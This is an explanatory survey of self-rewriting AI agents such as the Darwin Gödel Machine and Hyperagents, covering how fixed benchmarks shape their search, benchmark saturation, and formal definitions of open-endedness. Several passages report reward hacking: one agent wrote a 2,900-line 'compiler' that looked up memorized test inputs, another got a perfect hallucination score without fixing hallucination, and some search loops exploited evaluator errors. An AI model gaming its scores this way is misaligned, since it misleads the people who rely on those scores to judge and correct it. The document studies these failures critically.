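# Whether self-improving agents can escape fixed benchmark objectives through open-endedness

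## What is a self-rewriting agent, and what is its target?

A self-rewriting agent is an AI program that edits its own code to produce its successor. Usually, a search process generates many edited versions, tests each on a set of tasks that people have chosen, and builds further on the versions that score well. The idea is decades older than any working system. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1966 about machines that could design better machines, and in 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward. Such proofs are infeasible for realistic software, so current systems, including the one that Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), run each new version and record its score instead. Much of the dispute over these agents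 is about whether a score is an adequate substitute for a proof.

### The model and its scaffold

A foundation model is a large pretrained model, in these systems a language model that takes in text and produces text. Alone, it keeps nothing from one call to the next and cannot open a file or run a program. Other software has to supply those abilities. In their survey, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, call this software the scaffold (many papers say "harness") and write an agent as a pair:

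A = (θ, Σ), where Σ = (p, m, T, g)

Here θ stands for the weights of the foundation model and Σ for the scaffold, which consists of prompts p, memory m, tools T and control logic g, such as a rule that sends failing code back for another attempt. An agent is the model and the scaffold together. It reads the state of its files, takes an action, reads the result and repeats this cycle until a stopping condition holds.

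Such an agent can improve through a change to its weights θ or its scaffold Σ. Training new weights is slow and expensive, while an edit to the scaffold takes minutes and is easy to undo. Most self-rewriting agents therefore keep the model's weights frozen and rewrite only the code around the model.

### A coding task with hidden tests

Suppose someone gives a coding agent a folder of files and asks it to write a program that scores a game of bowling. The agent reads the files, writes some code, tries it out and submits its edits. A separate test program, which the agent never sees while it works, then runs the code on several games and compares the results with the correct scores. The task counts as solved only if every test passes, with no partial credit.

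Bowling is one of the exercises in Polyglot, a benchmark for coding agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score here is the share of tasks the agent solves on its first attempt. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used 60 Polyglot tasks to guide a self-improvement search and kept another 165 for a final measurement.

The objective is the quantity a search uses to decide which candidates to keep or build on. In this experiment, it was the agent's score on the 60 tasks. The score on the 165 held-out tasks was not part of the objective, because no decision during the search depended on it.

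The score also depends on which tasks make up the 60. The task distribution is the range of tasks on which a search tries its candidates, and how often each kind appears. Twelve of the 60 are in the programming language Java and five are in C++, so an edit that helps only with Java can move the score more than twice as far as one that helps only with C++, even if nobody intended Java to count for more. Skill at a kind of task that does not appear, such as explaining a program to a beginner, does not affect the score.

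### The loop

The search in *Hyperagents* starts from one simple agent, a set of tasks and a maximum number of rounds. It scores the first agent and stores it. Then it repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a parent from the stored agents.
2. Let the parent edit its own code, which yields a child.
3. Run the child on the tasks and record its score.
4. Store the child with its score, provided that it still runs.

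In the second step, the parent receives the location of its own code, the results of earlier evaluations, the number of rounds left, and an instruction to modify any part of the code. Some of the resulting edits concern the improvement process more than the tasks. In one run, the agents wrote a module that logged each generation's score and checked whether scores were trending upward. They also kept notes. In one, they wrote that generation 55 was the most accurate at predicting which research papers a conference would accept but rejected too many, and that generation 64 was better balanced. They added that a later version should combine the two.

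The archive is the store of earlier candidates, and it keeps weaker agents available as well as the best one. A search that kept only the best agent so far could easily get stuck, because it may reach an agent that no small edit can improve. A weaker agent may contain the start of something better, such as a half-finished memory system that makes it fail a few tasks for now. Researchers call such a candidate a stepping stone, because it leads to better agents later.

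The rule for picking parents determines how much the search uses stepping stones. Zhang and colleagues weight each agent by the product of 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))) and 1/(1 + n), where α is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and n is the number of working children the agent has. If the three best agents score 50, 45 and 40 percent, m is 45 percent. If the leader has four children, its weight is 0.62 × 1/5, or about 0.12. If the agent at 40 percent has no children, its weight is 0.38, so the search will pick it about three times as often as the leader. Even a childless agent at 20 percent has a weight of 0.08.

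So the search is much less greedy than one that always builds on the best agent so far. But the score still affects every choice of parent, and agents with few children get a bonus whether or not they do anything new.

### What people decide

People settle five things before such a run begins. For the Polyglot experiment in *Hyperagents* they were these:

| Choice | What the researchers chose |
|---|---|
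| Tasks | 60 programming exercises in six languages |
| Scoring rule | Share of tasks on which every test passes at the first attempt; a child has to solve more than 40 percent of an initial ten before it tries the other fifty |
| Selection rule | The weight described above |
| Editable parts | Prompts, tools, memory, error handling, control flow and the procedure for self-modification, but neither the evaluator nor the model |
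| Stopping point | A number of rounds fixed in advance |

The evaluator is whatever test, program or model scores an agent's work. Zhang and colleagues did not let agents change it, for safety, to stop them from tampering with their own scores, and to keep runs comparable. They let agents alter the selection rule only in a preliminary side experiment.

These choices can matter more than how clever the edits are. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes 123 rounds of a loop that discovers robot skills. It attributes what the loop learned to the evaluators, the rules for accepting changes and the memory, not to the component that proposed the changes. The loop exploited the evaluator's errors by default, which made them a second target, and a more capable proposer exploited them faster. This evidence comes from a single project, though the mechanism does not depend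 on robots.

### Saturation and proxy gaming

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates better agents from worse ones. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) count a benchmark as saturated if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. They found saturation in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks. This is a serious problem for a self-improvement loop, which has no other measure of progress. In *Who evaluates the evaluator*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report that their own long searches stalled under a fixed evaluation once every candidate looked about equally good.

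Some of the slowdown in an agent's gains comes from measuring them with a bounded score. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compares such a score to an exam marked out of a hundred, where all future gains together cannot exceed the marks not yet earned. Over an endless series of improvements, the gains must therefore shrink towards zero. This limit applies to the score rather than to ability. An agent that solves all 60 exercises might still become a much better programmer, but its score could not rise, so the loop would not favour the better version.

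Proxy gaming, which many papers call reward hacking, means raising a score without improving what the score was meant to measure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) flags proxy gaming when the measured score rises from one step to the next while an independent assessment of the same work falls. This test misses exploits that raise the score but leave the quality of the work unchanged.

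*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effect in 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Agents could see tests that checked each required feature separately, but not a second set that checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might try joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, while a hidden test would require both in a single query. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones varied widely. The severe gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent assigned to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines that looked up memorized test inputs.

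Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. A model that cannot make its features work together will also leave a gap, and weaker models had larger gaps. The fake compiler is a clearer case of reward hacking. More searching did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

Hiding the tests does not remove the problem from a self-improvement loop either. The agent that solves the bowling task does not see the tests, but the search selects agents by their test results, and a parent agent can read the evaluations of earlier agents before it edits its code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that holding back a final set of tasks prevents those tasks from leaking directly but does not rule out gaming of the training score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) draws the practical lesson that every available action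 that can raise the score is part of the effective task.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that a chain of updates can raise the measured score and lower the true score at every step. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

### The dispute over the target

Iacob and colleagues argue against fixed tests because the quality of the test limits how good the agent can become. In a narrow sense, this is nearly true by definition. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, define self-improvement as producing a better version of a system or its outputs, where some evaluator determines what "better" means, and a loop cannot select for a quality that its evaluator does not detect. The broader claim that the agent gains no other ability is empirical and could well be false, since an agent that learns to keep careful notes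 for one benchmark may also do better on another.

Other researchers accept the narrow claim and want to change the target. Zhang and colleagues list the fixed task distribution as the first limitation of their system, and suggest generating new tasks that adapt to what the agents can do. The idea has also attracted funding. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company expects the fastest route to superintelligence to be AI that improves itself through "open-ended algorithms".

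One worry is that a target that can change freely is not a target at all. Iacob and colleagues, who propose letting the evaluation change, concede that a fixed test works because it stays the same long enough for "improvement" to mean something. A changing test removes the limit on how far an agent can improve, but it may also remove the basis for saying that the agent has improved at all. There is also doubt about how much can change, since Zhang and colleagues observe that every system built so far has some fixed boundary, if only its hardware, execution environment and objective. A system that writes its own tasks still needs a rule for deciding which ones to keep, and a person may have written that rule.

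Most existing evidence comes from loops with fixed targets. Chen and colleagues sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all study improvement against a fixed, external evaluator. The sorting was partly automatic and the sample was incomplete, but those limitations can't explain such a large imbalance.

The other camp's alternative is open-endedness. A process is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new and worth learning from, and has no final goal that would complete it. The usual examples are biological evolution and human science.

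Proposals for building open-endedness into machines differ in how they treat the target. People can keep supplying new benchmarks as the old ones stop being useful. A search can reward novelty instead of a score. A system can generate its own environments, or a language model can set itself problems, and another model can judge which of them are interesting. The evaluator can change along with the agents, or a machine can learn its own objective. *RSI-Env* (2026) gave an agent a broad goal and no benchmark feedback, but still used benchmarks to measure whether the agent had improved.

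## Do today's self-rewriting agents only climb a benchmark?

The claim that self-rewriting agents only climb a benchmark can mean that they overfit, learning tricks that work only on the tasks used in the search. It can also mean that the search selects only for higher scores on those tasks. The search can have this fixed objective even if the agents learn skills that are useful elsewhere. Much of the evidence on both points comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) of 2025 and its 2026 successor, Hyperagents.

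### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The DGM starts from one simple coding agent with two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other is an editor that can only display or overwrite whole files. The system then produces one new agent in each of 80 iterations.

Each iteration starts by choosing a parent. Zhang and colleagues weight agents by score and number of working children, almost exactly as in the later Hyperagents. The main difference is that they fix the midpoint m at 50 percent, while in Hyperagents it follows the best agents' scores. With the midpoint fixed, an agent that scores 50 percent and has nine working children is about as likely to be chosen as a childless agent that scores 20 percent.

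Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, proposed a change in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, although they describe the parent as analysing its own evaluation logs and proposing what to build. o1 received the parent's code, the log of a failed attempt, the hidden tests, the test results and a fixed prompt asking for one general improvement. It wrote its idea as a feature request, which the parent then implemented in its own code.

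Because o1 is shown the hidden tests, it could suggest hard-coding the answers. The prompt rules out improvements specific to one task, and the researchers found no hard-coded answers when they read the logs and edits. A manual check would catch blatant cheating more easily than it would catch a tool that happens to suit the tested projects.

The new agent is then tested in stages, which saves money on bad agents. It first tries ten tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it passes, it tries 50 more. On SWE-bench, the more expensive of the study's two benchmarks, an agent goes on to a set of 200 tasks if it solves over 40 percent of those 60 and ranks in the archive's top two.

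Finally, the agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, however low its score. Only about half of the agents in the SWE-bench run met this condition. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents. A search that accepted only improvements would have discarded both.

### What the scores measure

SWE-bench consists of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The agent has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. Over 80 iterations, the DGM's score on its SWE-bench tasks rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, the set of programming exercises in several languages, its score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark.

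These results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the edits and solved the SWE-bench tasks, while o3-mini solved the Polyglot tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later system that reached 78.3 percent on a 60-task SWE-bench subset and 93.3 percent on Polyglot with a 2026 model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The later system uses a different model and a different search, so the comparison cannot show which search is better. Its Polyglot score suggests that the benchmark has little room left to measure progress.

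The SWE-bench score covers only a few projects, and the search used the same tasks to judge agents. Of the first 60 tasks, 35 come from the web framework Django and 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx, and most of the 140 tasks added for the strongest agents also come from Django. The full Polyglot result is better evidence because most of those tasks played no part in the search. The gain there was 16.5 percentage points, compared with 24 on the search tasks.

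The edits that produced these gains look like ordinary software engineering. The DGM changed its editing tool so that agents could view selected lines and replace a specific string instead of rewriting a whole file to fix one line. It also made agents attempt a task several times, consider earlier attempts, and ask a model to choose the best solution. None of these changes depends on a particular benchmark.

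### What the archive and self-modification contribute

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved. The Polyglot scores are for the 50-task subset.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always picks the highest-scoring agent as parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
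| Starting agent writes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive: always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Removing the archive almost eliminates the DGM's gains, but this is a weak baseline because it has to build on its latest agent even when the latest edit made the agent worse. A stronger baseline always builds on the best agent, and the DGM still beats it by about ten points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot.

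In the self-modification comparison, the starting agent wrote every edit, so improvements to the agent never helped write later edits. The system still achieved about three fifths of the full gain on each benchmark. Most of the improvement therefore came from searching over edits, with a smaller part from better agents writing better edits.

These differences are fairly large compared with the noise on Polyglot, where three full DGM runs averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs on SWE-bench, where one run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, and each reduced version cost about $10,000.

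In the DGM paper, "open-ended exploration" refers to how the search uses its archive to move between agents, and the ablations suggest that exploring this way helps. The objective is still the benchmark score, unlike in novelty search, which rewards candidates for being different.

### Making the improver editable

The DGM relies on the fact that solving its benchmark and improving an agent are both coding tasks, so an agent that gets better at the benchmark should also get better at rewriting itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues point out that this is not true in other domains. Learning to write better poetry, for example, does not teach an agent to edit its own code. The DGM's handwritten prompt for proposing changes is also designed for coding tasks.

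The proposed solution is a hyperagent, a single editable program that contains two agents. The task agent solves the tasks, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. The hyperagent starts out simple, with a task agent that makes a single call to a model.

On Polyglot, this more general system did about as well as the DGM when using the same 2024 and 2025 models. Its median score over five runs rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent on the full benchmark. The researchers then ran it for 100 iterations on two other kinds of task at once, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet writing the edits.

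In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics, the agent writes a reward function, a formula that scores how well a simulated four-legged robot is doing during training. The search used only the task of walking forward, but in the final test the agent had to write a reward function that would make the robot raise its torso as high as possible.

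The table gives median scores on held-out tests. For paper review, the score is the share of correct predictions.

| Method | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with its proposal prompt rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, with the first meta agent writing every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
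| Hyperagents, without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored zero in paper review because it gave its answers in a format the scoring program could not read. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement consists of learning the correct format. A program that accepted every paper would be right about half the time, and one agent that accepted 99 percent of papers was right on 49 percent. The useful gain in judgement is therefore closer to a rise from 0.5 to 0.71 than to one from 0 to 0.71. The two reduced versions probably also scored zero because most of their runs never produced reliably readable answers.

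Hyperagents has a modest advantage over the human-designed reviewer. Its 95 percent interval runs from 0.590 to 0.750, which includes the reviewer's 0.630. The acceptance decisions are also public, and the researchers say they did not control for models having memorized them.

The robotics result is a better test of general skill because the final task differs from the one used in the search. Rewarding height alone makes the robot stand as tall as it can. A higher score requires a jump, which starts with a crouch, so a good reward function must allow a temporary loss of height. The evolved agents almost always wrote reward functions that led to jumping, while those written by the DGM with a rewritten prompt often led only to standing.

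Hyperagents did not significantly outperform that hand-adapted DGM on either task, but the system reached a similar level without a person rewriting the proposal prompt for each new field.

### Does the system learn how to improve?

A higher score does not show that the meta agent has become better at its job. To measure this separately, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k, or imp@k. A fixed meta agent gets k attempts to produce better task agents from a given starting agent, and then

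imp@k = score of the best new task agent − score of the starting task agent

The researchers choose the best new agent on validation tasks and report its gain on separate test tasks. The meta agent cannot change during the measurement, so a large gain must come from skill it already had.

They applied the measure to a new field, the grading of solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems. The agent receives a problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and grading guidelines, and assigns one of four grades. Its score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts.

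The researchers picked hyperagents whose descendants had improved quickly in earlier runs on paper review and robotics. They multiplied each descendant's gain over the agent by 0.6 for every generation separating them, then averaged the results. A child that scored ten points higher than the agent would count for six points, and an equally good grandchild for 3.6. This favours agents that are good at producing successors, even if their own scores are mediocre.

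These transferred hyperagents had a median imp@50 of 0.630, compared with 0.0 for both the initial agent and agents transferred in the same way from the hand-adapted DGM. To find out which half of the hyperagent mattered, the researchers undid either the edits to the task agent or the edits to the meta agent before starting.

| What they transferred | Median imp@50 | Lowest of five runs | Highest of five runs |
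|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Only the task agent | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Only the meta agent | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Both agents | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

This is good evidence that the meta agent learned something it could use elsewhere. Besides memory and score tracking, the evolved meta agents had code that checked for lopsided predictions, such as accepting nearly every paper, and warned later versions about them. They also adapted to the number of iterations left, making ambitious changes early in a run and small, safe ones towards the end.

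The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the starting task agent again scored zero due to its output format, so a meta agent that had learned to repair formats could gain a lot from that alone. The meta agent did more than repair the format, since the score of 0.63 is close to the 0.67 of ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader. But a starting agent with the correct format would have been a more informative baseline.

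Another experiment avoids this problem by starting from ProofAutoGrader itself, together with a transferred meta agent. After 200 iterations, accuracy on the whole grading benchmark had risen from 56.1 to 60.1 percent. The new grader was better at recognizing partly correct solutions and somewhat worse at recognizing fully correct ones. Its average grading error barely changed.

There is less evidence that improvements compound, meaning that each round of learning makes the next more productive. After 200 iterations of self-improvement on maths grading, transferred hyperagents scored 0.640 and those that started from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier experience gave the transferred hyperagents a head start, but the experiment gives little reason to think it raised their final score.

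### What each system may change

Hyperagents lets the agent edit an important part of the system that was previously fixed, the procedure for deciding what to change. Most of what defines the target remains fixed.

| Part | DGM | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and workflow for solving tasks | Editable | Editable |
| Code that carries out self-modification | Editable, as part of the coding agent | Editable, as the meta agent |
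| Procedure for proposing changes | Fixed prompt and a separate model | Editable |
| Parent selection | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments, editable in a preliminary one |
| Rules for the archive | Fixed | Fixed |
| Tasks and evaluator | Fixed | Fixed |
| Foundation models | Frozen | Frozen |
| Number of iterations | Fixed | Fixed |

In the preliminary experiment on parent selection, the system first picked parents at random, and the most recent agent could rewrite that rule. In every run, the agents soon replaced random choice with versions of the upper confidence bound, a standard statistical method that adds a bonus for options the search has rarely tried. In some runs, they also added code that increased exploration when scores stopped rising.

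The average test score over paper review and robotics was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the rule the researchers had designed, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the evolved rules became too complicated and sensitive.

Even a much better selection rule would not have changed the objective. The agents could decide how to use the scores when choosing parents, but the same tasks and evaluator still produced those scores.

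### Do the gains carry over?

The DGM paper reports several results that are evidence against overfitting. Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent from the SWE-bench run on Polyglot, where it solved 28.9 percent of the tasks, compared with 14.2 percent for the starting agent. That is nearly as many as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot, which solved 30.7 percent. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was weaker, with the score rising from 20.0 to 24.5 percent.

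Another search used only Polyglot's Python tasks. The resulting agent did almost as well in the other languages as an agent from a search that included them.

Transfer between models was uneven. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5 percent of 200 tasks, compared with 19.0 percent for the starting agent. With o3-mini, the scores were 33.0 and 23.0 percent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini beat the starting agent by only 1.2 or 1.3 percentage points, or about three tasks, when both used the same Claude model. Zhang and colleagues take these results as further evidence of generality, but the evidence is weak. On Polyglot, the starting agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.0 percent of tasks, more than the evolved agent solved with o3-mini, so replacing the model helped as much as the whole search.

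An outside test of Hyperagents also found mixed results. In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) let agents revise themselves while playing one game, then tested them on new versions of that game, harder versions and different games. Hyperagents improved on new versions in five of six games, and on harder versions in five of six. They improved in only two of six cases when moved to a different game that required the same main ability, such as planning or reasoning.

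An agent that had practised on a combat game did slightly better on a farming game than an agent that had practised on farming, but practice on farming didn't improve performance on the combat game. So the agents do learn skills that carry over to other tasks, but it is hard to predict which tasks those skills will help with.

An average score can also hide losses. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) examined sixteen evolved agents from four methods and found that every one had become able to solve some tasks and unable to solve others. A search that selects only on the average can keep an edit that breaks an existing ability, provided the edit fixes more than it breaks.

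Selecting agents on the same tasks that guide their edits can inflate their scores. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026) describes a search that did this in a text-based world of household chores. Its agent scored 100 percent on the search tasks but 66.7 percent on new ones. When the researchers used separate tasks for selection, the resulting agent scored 67.3 percent on new tasks. The two agents were about equally capable, but the first agent's search score greatly overstated its ability. The DGM's SWE-bench score may be inflated in the same way, although its transfer results show that the underlying improvement is real.

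Apart from overfitting, the gains may simply come from using more computation. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) compared several methods on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, allowing each five attempts per task. A method that rewrites the scaffold raised the average score from 67.6 to 69.7 percent. Running the original agent five times and keeping any solution that passed the tests raised it to 82.0 percent. When the tests were unavailable and the agent had to pick its own best attempt, repeated attempts still scored higher than rewriting the scaffold, at 72.3 percent compared with 67.4 percent.

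Wang and colleagues did not test the DGM, and their five rounds were a short search compared with the DGM's 80 iterations. Their result is still relevant because one technique the DGM discovered is to make several attempts and choose among them. The DGM's better agents also cost more to run than its starting agent. The ablations do not compare the DGM with repeated attempts at equal cost, a comparison that would show how much of its gain comes from better tools and workflow.

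Wang and colleagues found that, in long games that gave detailed feedback, rewriting the scaffold outperformed repeatedly refining the agent's play under the same budget, by 80 percent on the puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and by 11 percent on another set of games.

### The target stays fixed

Self-rewriting agents do more than overfit to one benchmark. Agents that evolved on one benchmark have improved on others, and a meta agent that evolved on paper review and robotics was useful for maths grading. But transfer does not show that the search's objective has changed. The search chose the ancestors of the agent that evolved on SWE-bench by their SWE-bench scores, even though that agent gained skills that also helped on Polyglot.

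Agents can also game a fixed target. In a side experiment, one DGM agent earned a perfect score on a measure of hallucination without solving the hallucination problem.

The researchers concede most of this. In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues say a key assumption is that coding benchmarks reflect the ability to self-improve. They suggest evolving the task distribution along with the agents, which would free self-improvement from a single objective, "as in true open-ended processes". In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, which they think may be because the tasks and evaluation were fixed.

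That explanation is plausible but untested. The frozen models could equally be limiting progress, since a scaffold can only improve a given model's results so far, and a bounded score would flatten in any case. Iterations are also an uneven measure of effort, because evolved agents can use more model calls in each one. *MetaShare* (2026) reports matching or exceeding the quality of Hyperagents in far fewer generations by running three meta agents that share what they learn, though self-modification costs about three times as much per generation. Separating these causes would require running the same loop with the same models and budget, once with fixed tasks and once with changing ones.

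Most later work has improved the search without changing its objective. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) notes that progress has concentrated on the archive and on how the search picks agents from it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, for instance, scores a potential parent by how well its descendants perform. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws every batch of training tasks from five benchmarks, so an edit has to work in several fields at once. This makes narrow tricks less effective, but people still chose the five benchmarks in advance. The Red Queen Gödel Machine departs further from the DGM by letting the evaluator change during the search.

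## What is open-endedness, and does AI need it?

The idea of an AI system that keeps improving without a final target is older than today's self-rewriting agents. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposed an AI-generating algorithm, a program that starts simple and learns how to produce general AI. Clune later co-wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, but the earlier proposal is more ambitious because the algorithm would also have to invent the tasks it learns from.

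### The case for automating everything

According to Clune, most AI researchers follow a manual approach: they invent the parts of an intelligent machine one at a time, such as memory modules and exploration methods, and assume that someone will eventually combine them. Clune doubts that combining them will be easy. The machine might need hundreds of parts, a part that works well with some may fail with others, and small teams that publish a few papers a year are badly suited to a project of that size.

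An AI-generating algorithm would learn the parts instead. It has three pillars:

- **Learned architectures:** a search finds the structure of the neural network.
- **Learned learning algorithms:** the system finds the rules by which the network learns from experience.
- **Generated environments:** the system creates the worlds and tasks in which the network learns.

Clune considered generating environments the hardest of these, and little work on it existed in 2019. Hyperagents still leaves this part to people.

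One argument for the proposal comes from the history of machine learning. Early researchers in computer vision programmed their systems by hand. Later they designed features by hand, such as edge detectors, and used an algorithm that learned how to combine them. From about 2012, neural networks learned the whole process from images and performed better. Clune expects the design of learning systems to be automated in the same way, and notes that automated searches had already found the architectures with the best results on two image-recognition benchmarks.

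This history is good evidence for learning things instead of designing them by hand. It is much weaker evidence for open-endedness, because the vision systems and architecture searches all had a fixed measure of success, such as accuracy on labelled photographs.

Clune's other argument is that natural evolution, a very simple process, has already produced the human mind. Such a process can therefore work, though it took an amount of computation that Clune calls unfathomable. But we can't tell from a single success which ingredients mattered. *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks* (2018) describes a long debate among researchers in artificial life, who build evolving systems in software. Some think organisms became complex because of something in evolution itself, and others think it was because Earth was a rich place to evolve in, with its seasons, rare events and varied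 materials. If the second group is right, even an excellent evolutionary algorithm will stall in a simple artificial world.

Clune thought an AI-generating algorithm more likely than the manual approach to produce general AI first, but with high uncertainty.

### New, but learnable

Whether a system innovates endlessly depends on what counts as an innovation. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition of open-endedness. A system produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, such as scientific papers, game strategies or versions of an agent. An observer studies the first t artifacts and uses them to predict a later one, X_T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E is the average over any randomness in the system.

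The system is novel if, from any fixed history, there is always something harder to predict further ahead:

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is learnable if a longer history makes any given artifact easier to predict:

for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

The system is open-ended for that observer if both conditions hold. For example, a student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics even harder, but reading the earlier papers would make the later ones less surprising. *ROTATE* (2025) applies the same two conditions to its method for training agents to work with unfamiliar partners.

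Hughes and colleagues use two imaginary televisions to show why neither novelty nor learnability is enough alone. One television shows uniform random noise. Suppose the observer predicts a pixel's brightness by averaging the t values seen so far, and the loss is the squared error. If the brightness has variance v, the expected loss is v(1 + 1/t), which is 1.1v after ten frames and 1.01v after a hundred. The loss falls as the history grows, so the noise is learnable. But given any fixed history, the expected loss is the same for a frame a year away as for the next one. Later frames are no harder to predict, so the noise is not novel.

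Now suppose someone keeps switching the other television to a new channel, and each channel shows an arbitrary pattern unrelated to the rest. Each new channel may surprise the observer, but watching the earlier ones doesn't help to predict it, so this television can be novel but is not learnable.

### The choice of observer

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. While DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo was training, it was open-ended for human experts, because it kept finding strategies that surprised them and that they could study to improve. It would not be open-ended for an oracle that already knew the perfect strategy, because the oracle would never be surprised. Nor would it be open-ended for an average player, who would be surprised but would eventually be unable to learn anything from its play.

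Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the most important observers, but their definition also allows the observer to be an AI model or even the system itself. They require the observer to choose the loss without knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, the observer could pick a loss that makes the system look open-ended.

A system is infinitely open-ended if both conditions hold however long the observer watches, and finitely open-ended if they hold only up to some time horizon. AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned from a huge range of generated tasks, was open-ended for about a month of training before its novelty began to level off. The observer's memory can also set the limit. Someone who reads Wikipedia articles in a sensible order will keep finding new things and understanding them until they start to forget earlier articles. If they forget what a derivative is, they will find the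 article on the chain rule harder, so having read more no longer helps them understand what comes next.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places many current systems on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents. An observer who cares about test scores would consider Hyperagents finitely open-ended at best, since its progress levelled off.

### A random walk passes the test

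The definition also covers a process that nobody would call creative. Hughes and colleagues do not give this example, but it follows in a few lines from their two conditions.

Take a number that changes at every step by a random amount with mean zero and variance s, independently of all earlier steps. The observer sees the first t values and predicts that X_T will equal the last value seen, X_t. Under squared error, no other prediction does better on average. The difference between X_T and X_t is the sum of T − t independent steps, and the variances of independent steps add up, so

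E[(X_T − X_t)²] = (T − t)s

The expected squared error grows with T, so the walk is novel, and it shrinks as t grows, so the walk is also learnable. If s is 1, an observer who has seen ten values expects a squared error of 10 for the twentieth value and 20 for the thirtieth. After five more values, the expected squared error for the twentieth falls from 10 to 5. The calculation doesn't depend on a horizon, so the random walk is infinitely open-ended.

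Yet the observer learns only the walk's current position and never gets better at predicting the next step. Hughes and colleagues say their definition excludes white noise, but a random walk is a running total of white noise.

The walk no longer counts as open-ended if the observer has to predict each change instead of each value. The best guess is then always zero and the expected squared error is always s, so the walk is neither novel nor learnable. Hughes and colleagues accept that the loss represents what the observer finds interesting, and their restriction prevents the observer from tailoring it to the system. But the restriction doesn't determine which loss to choose, so what counts as "interesting" depends entirely on that choice. A self-rewriting agent that accumulated random edits could look open-ended to an observer who measured changes in its code, even if it never got better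 at anything.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing new and learnable behaviour without learning anything that improves its performance. They therefore define open-endedness in terms of reward. The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is the least information about the environment that an agent needs in order to choose an action with an expected reward of at least ρ:

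B_ρ = the smallest I(θ; A) for which the expected reward of A is at least ρ

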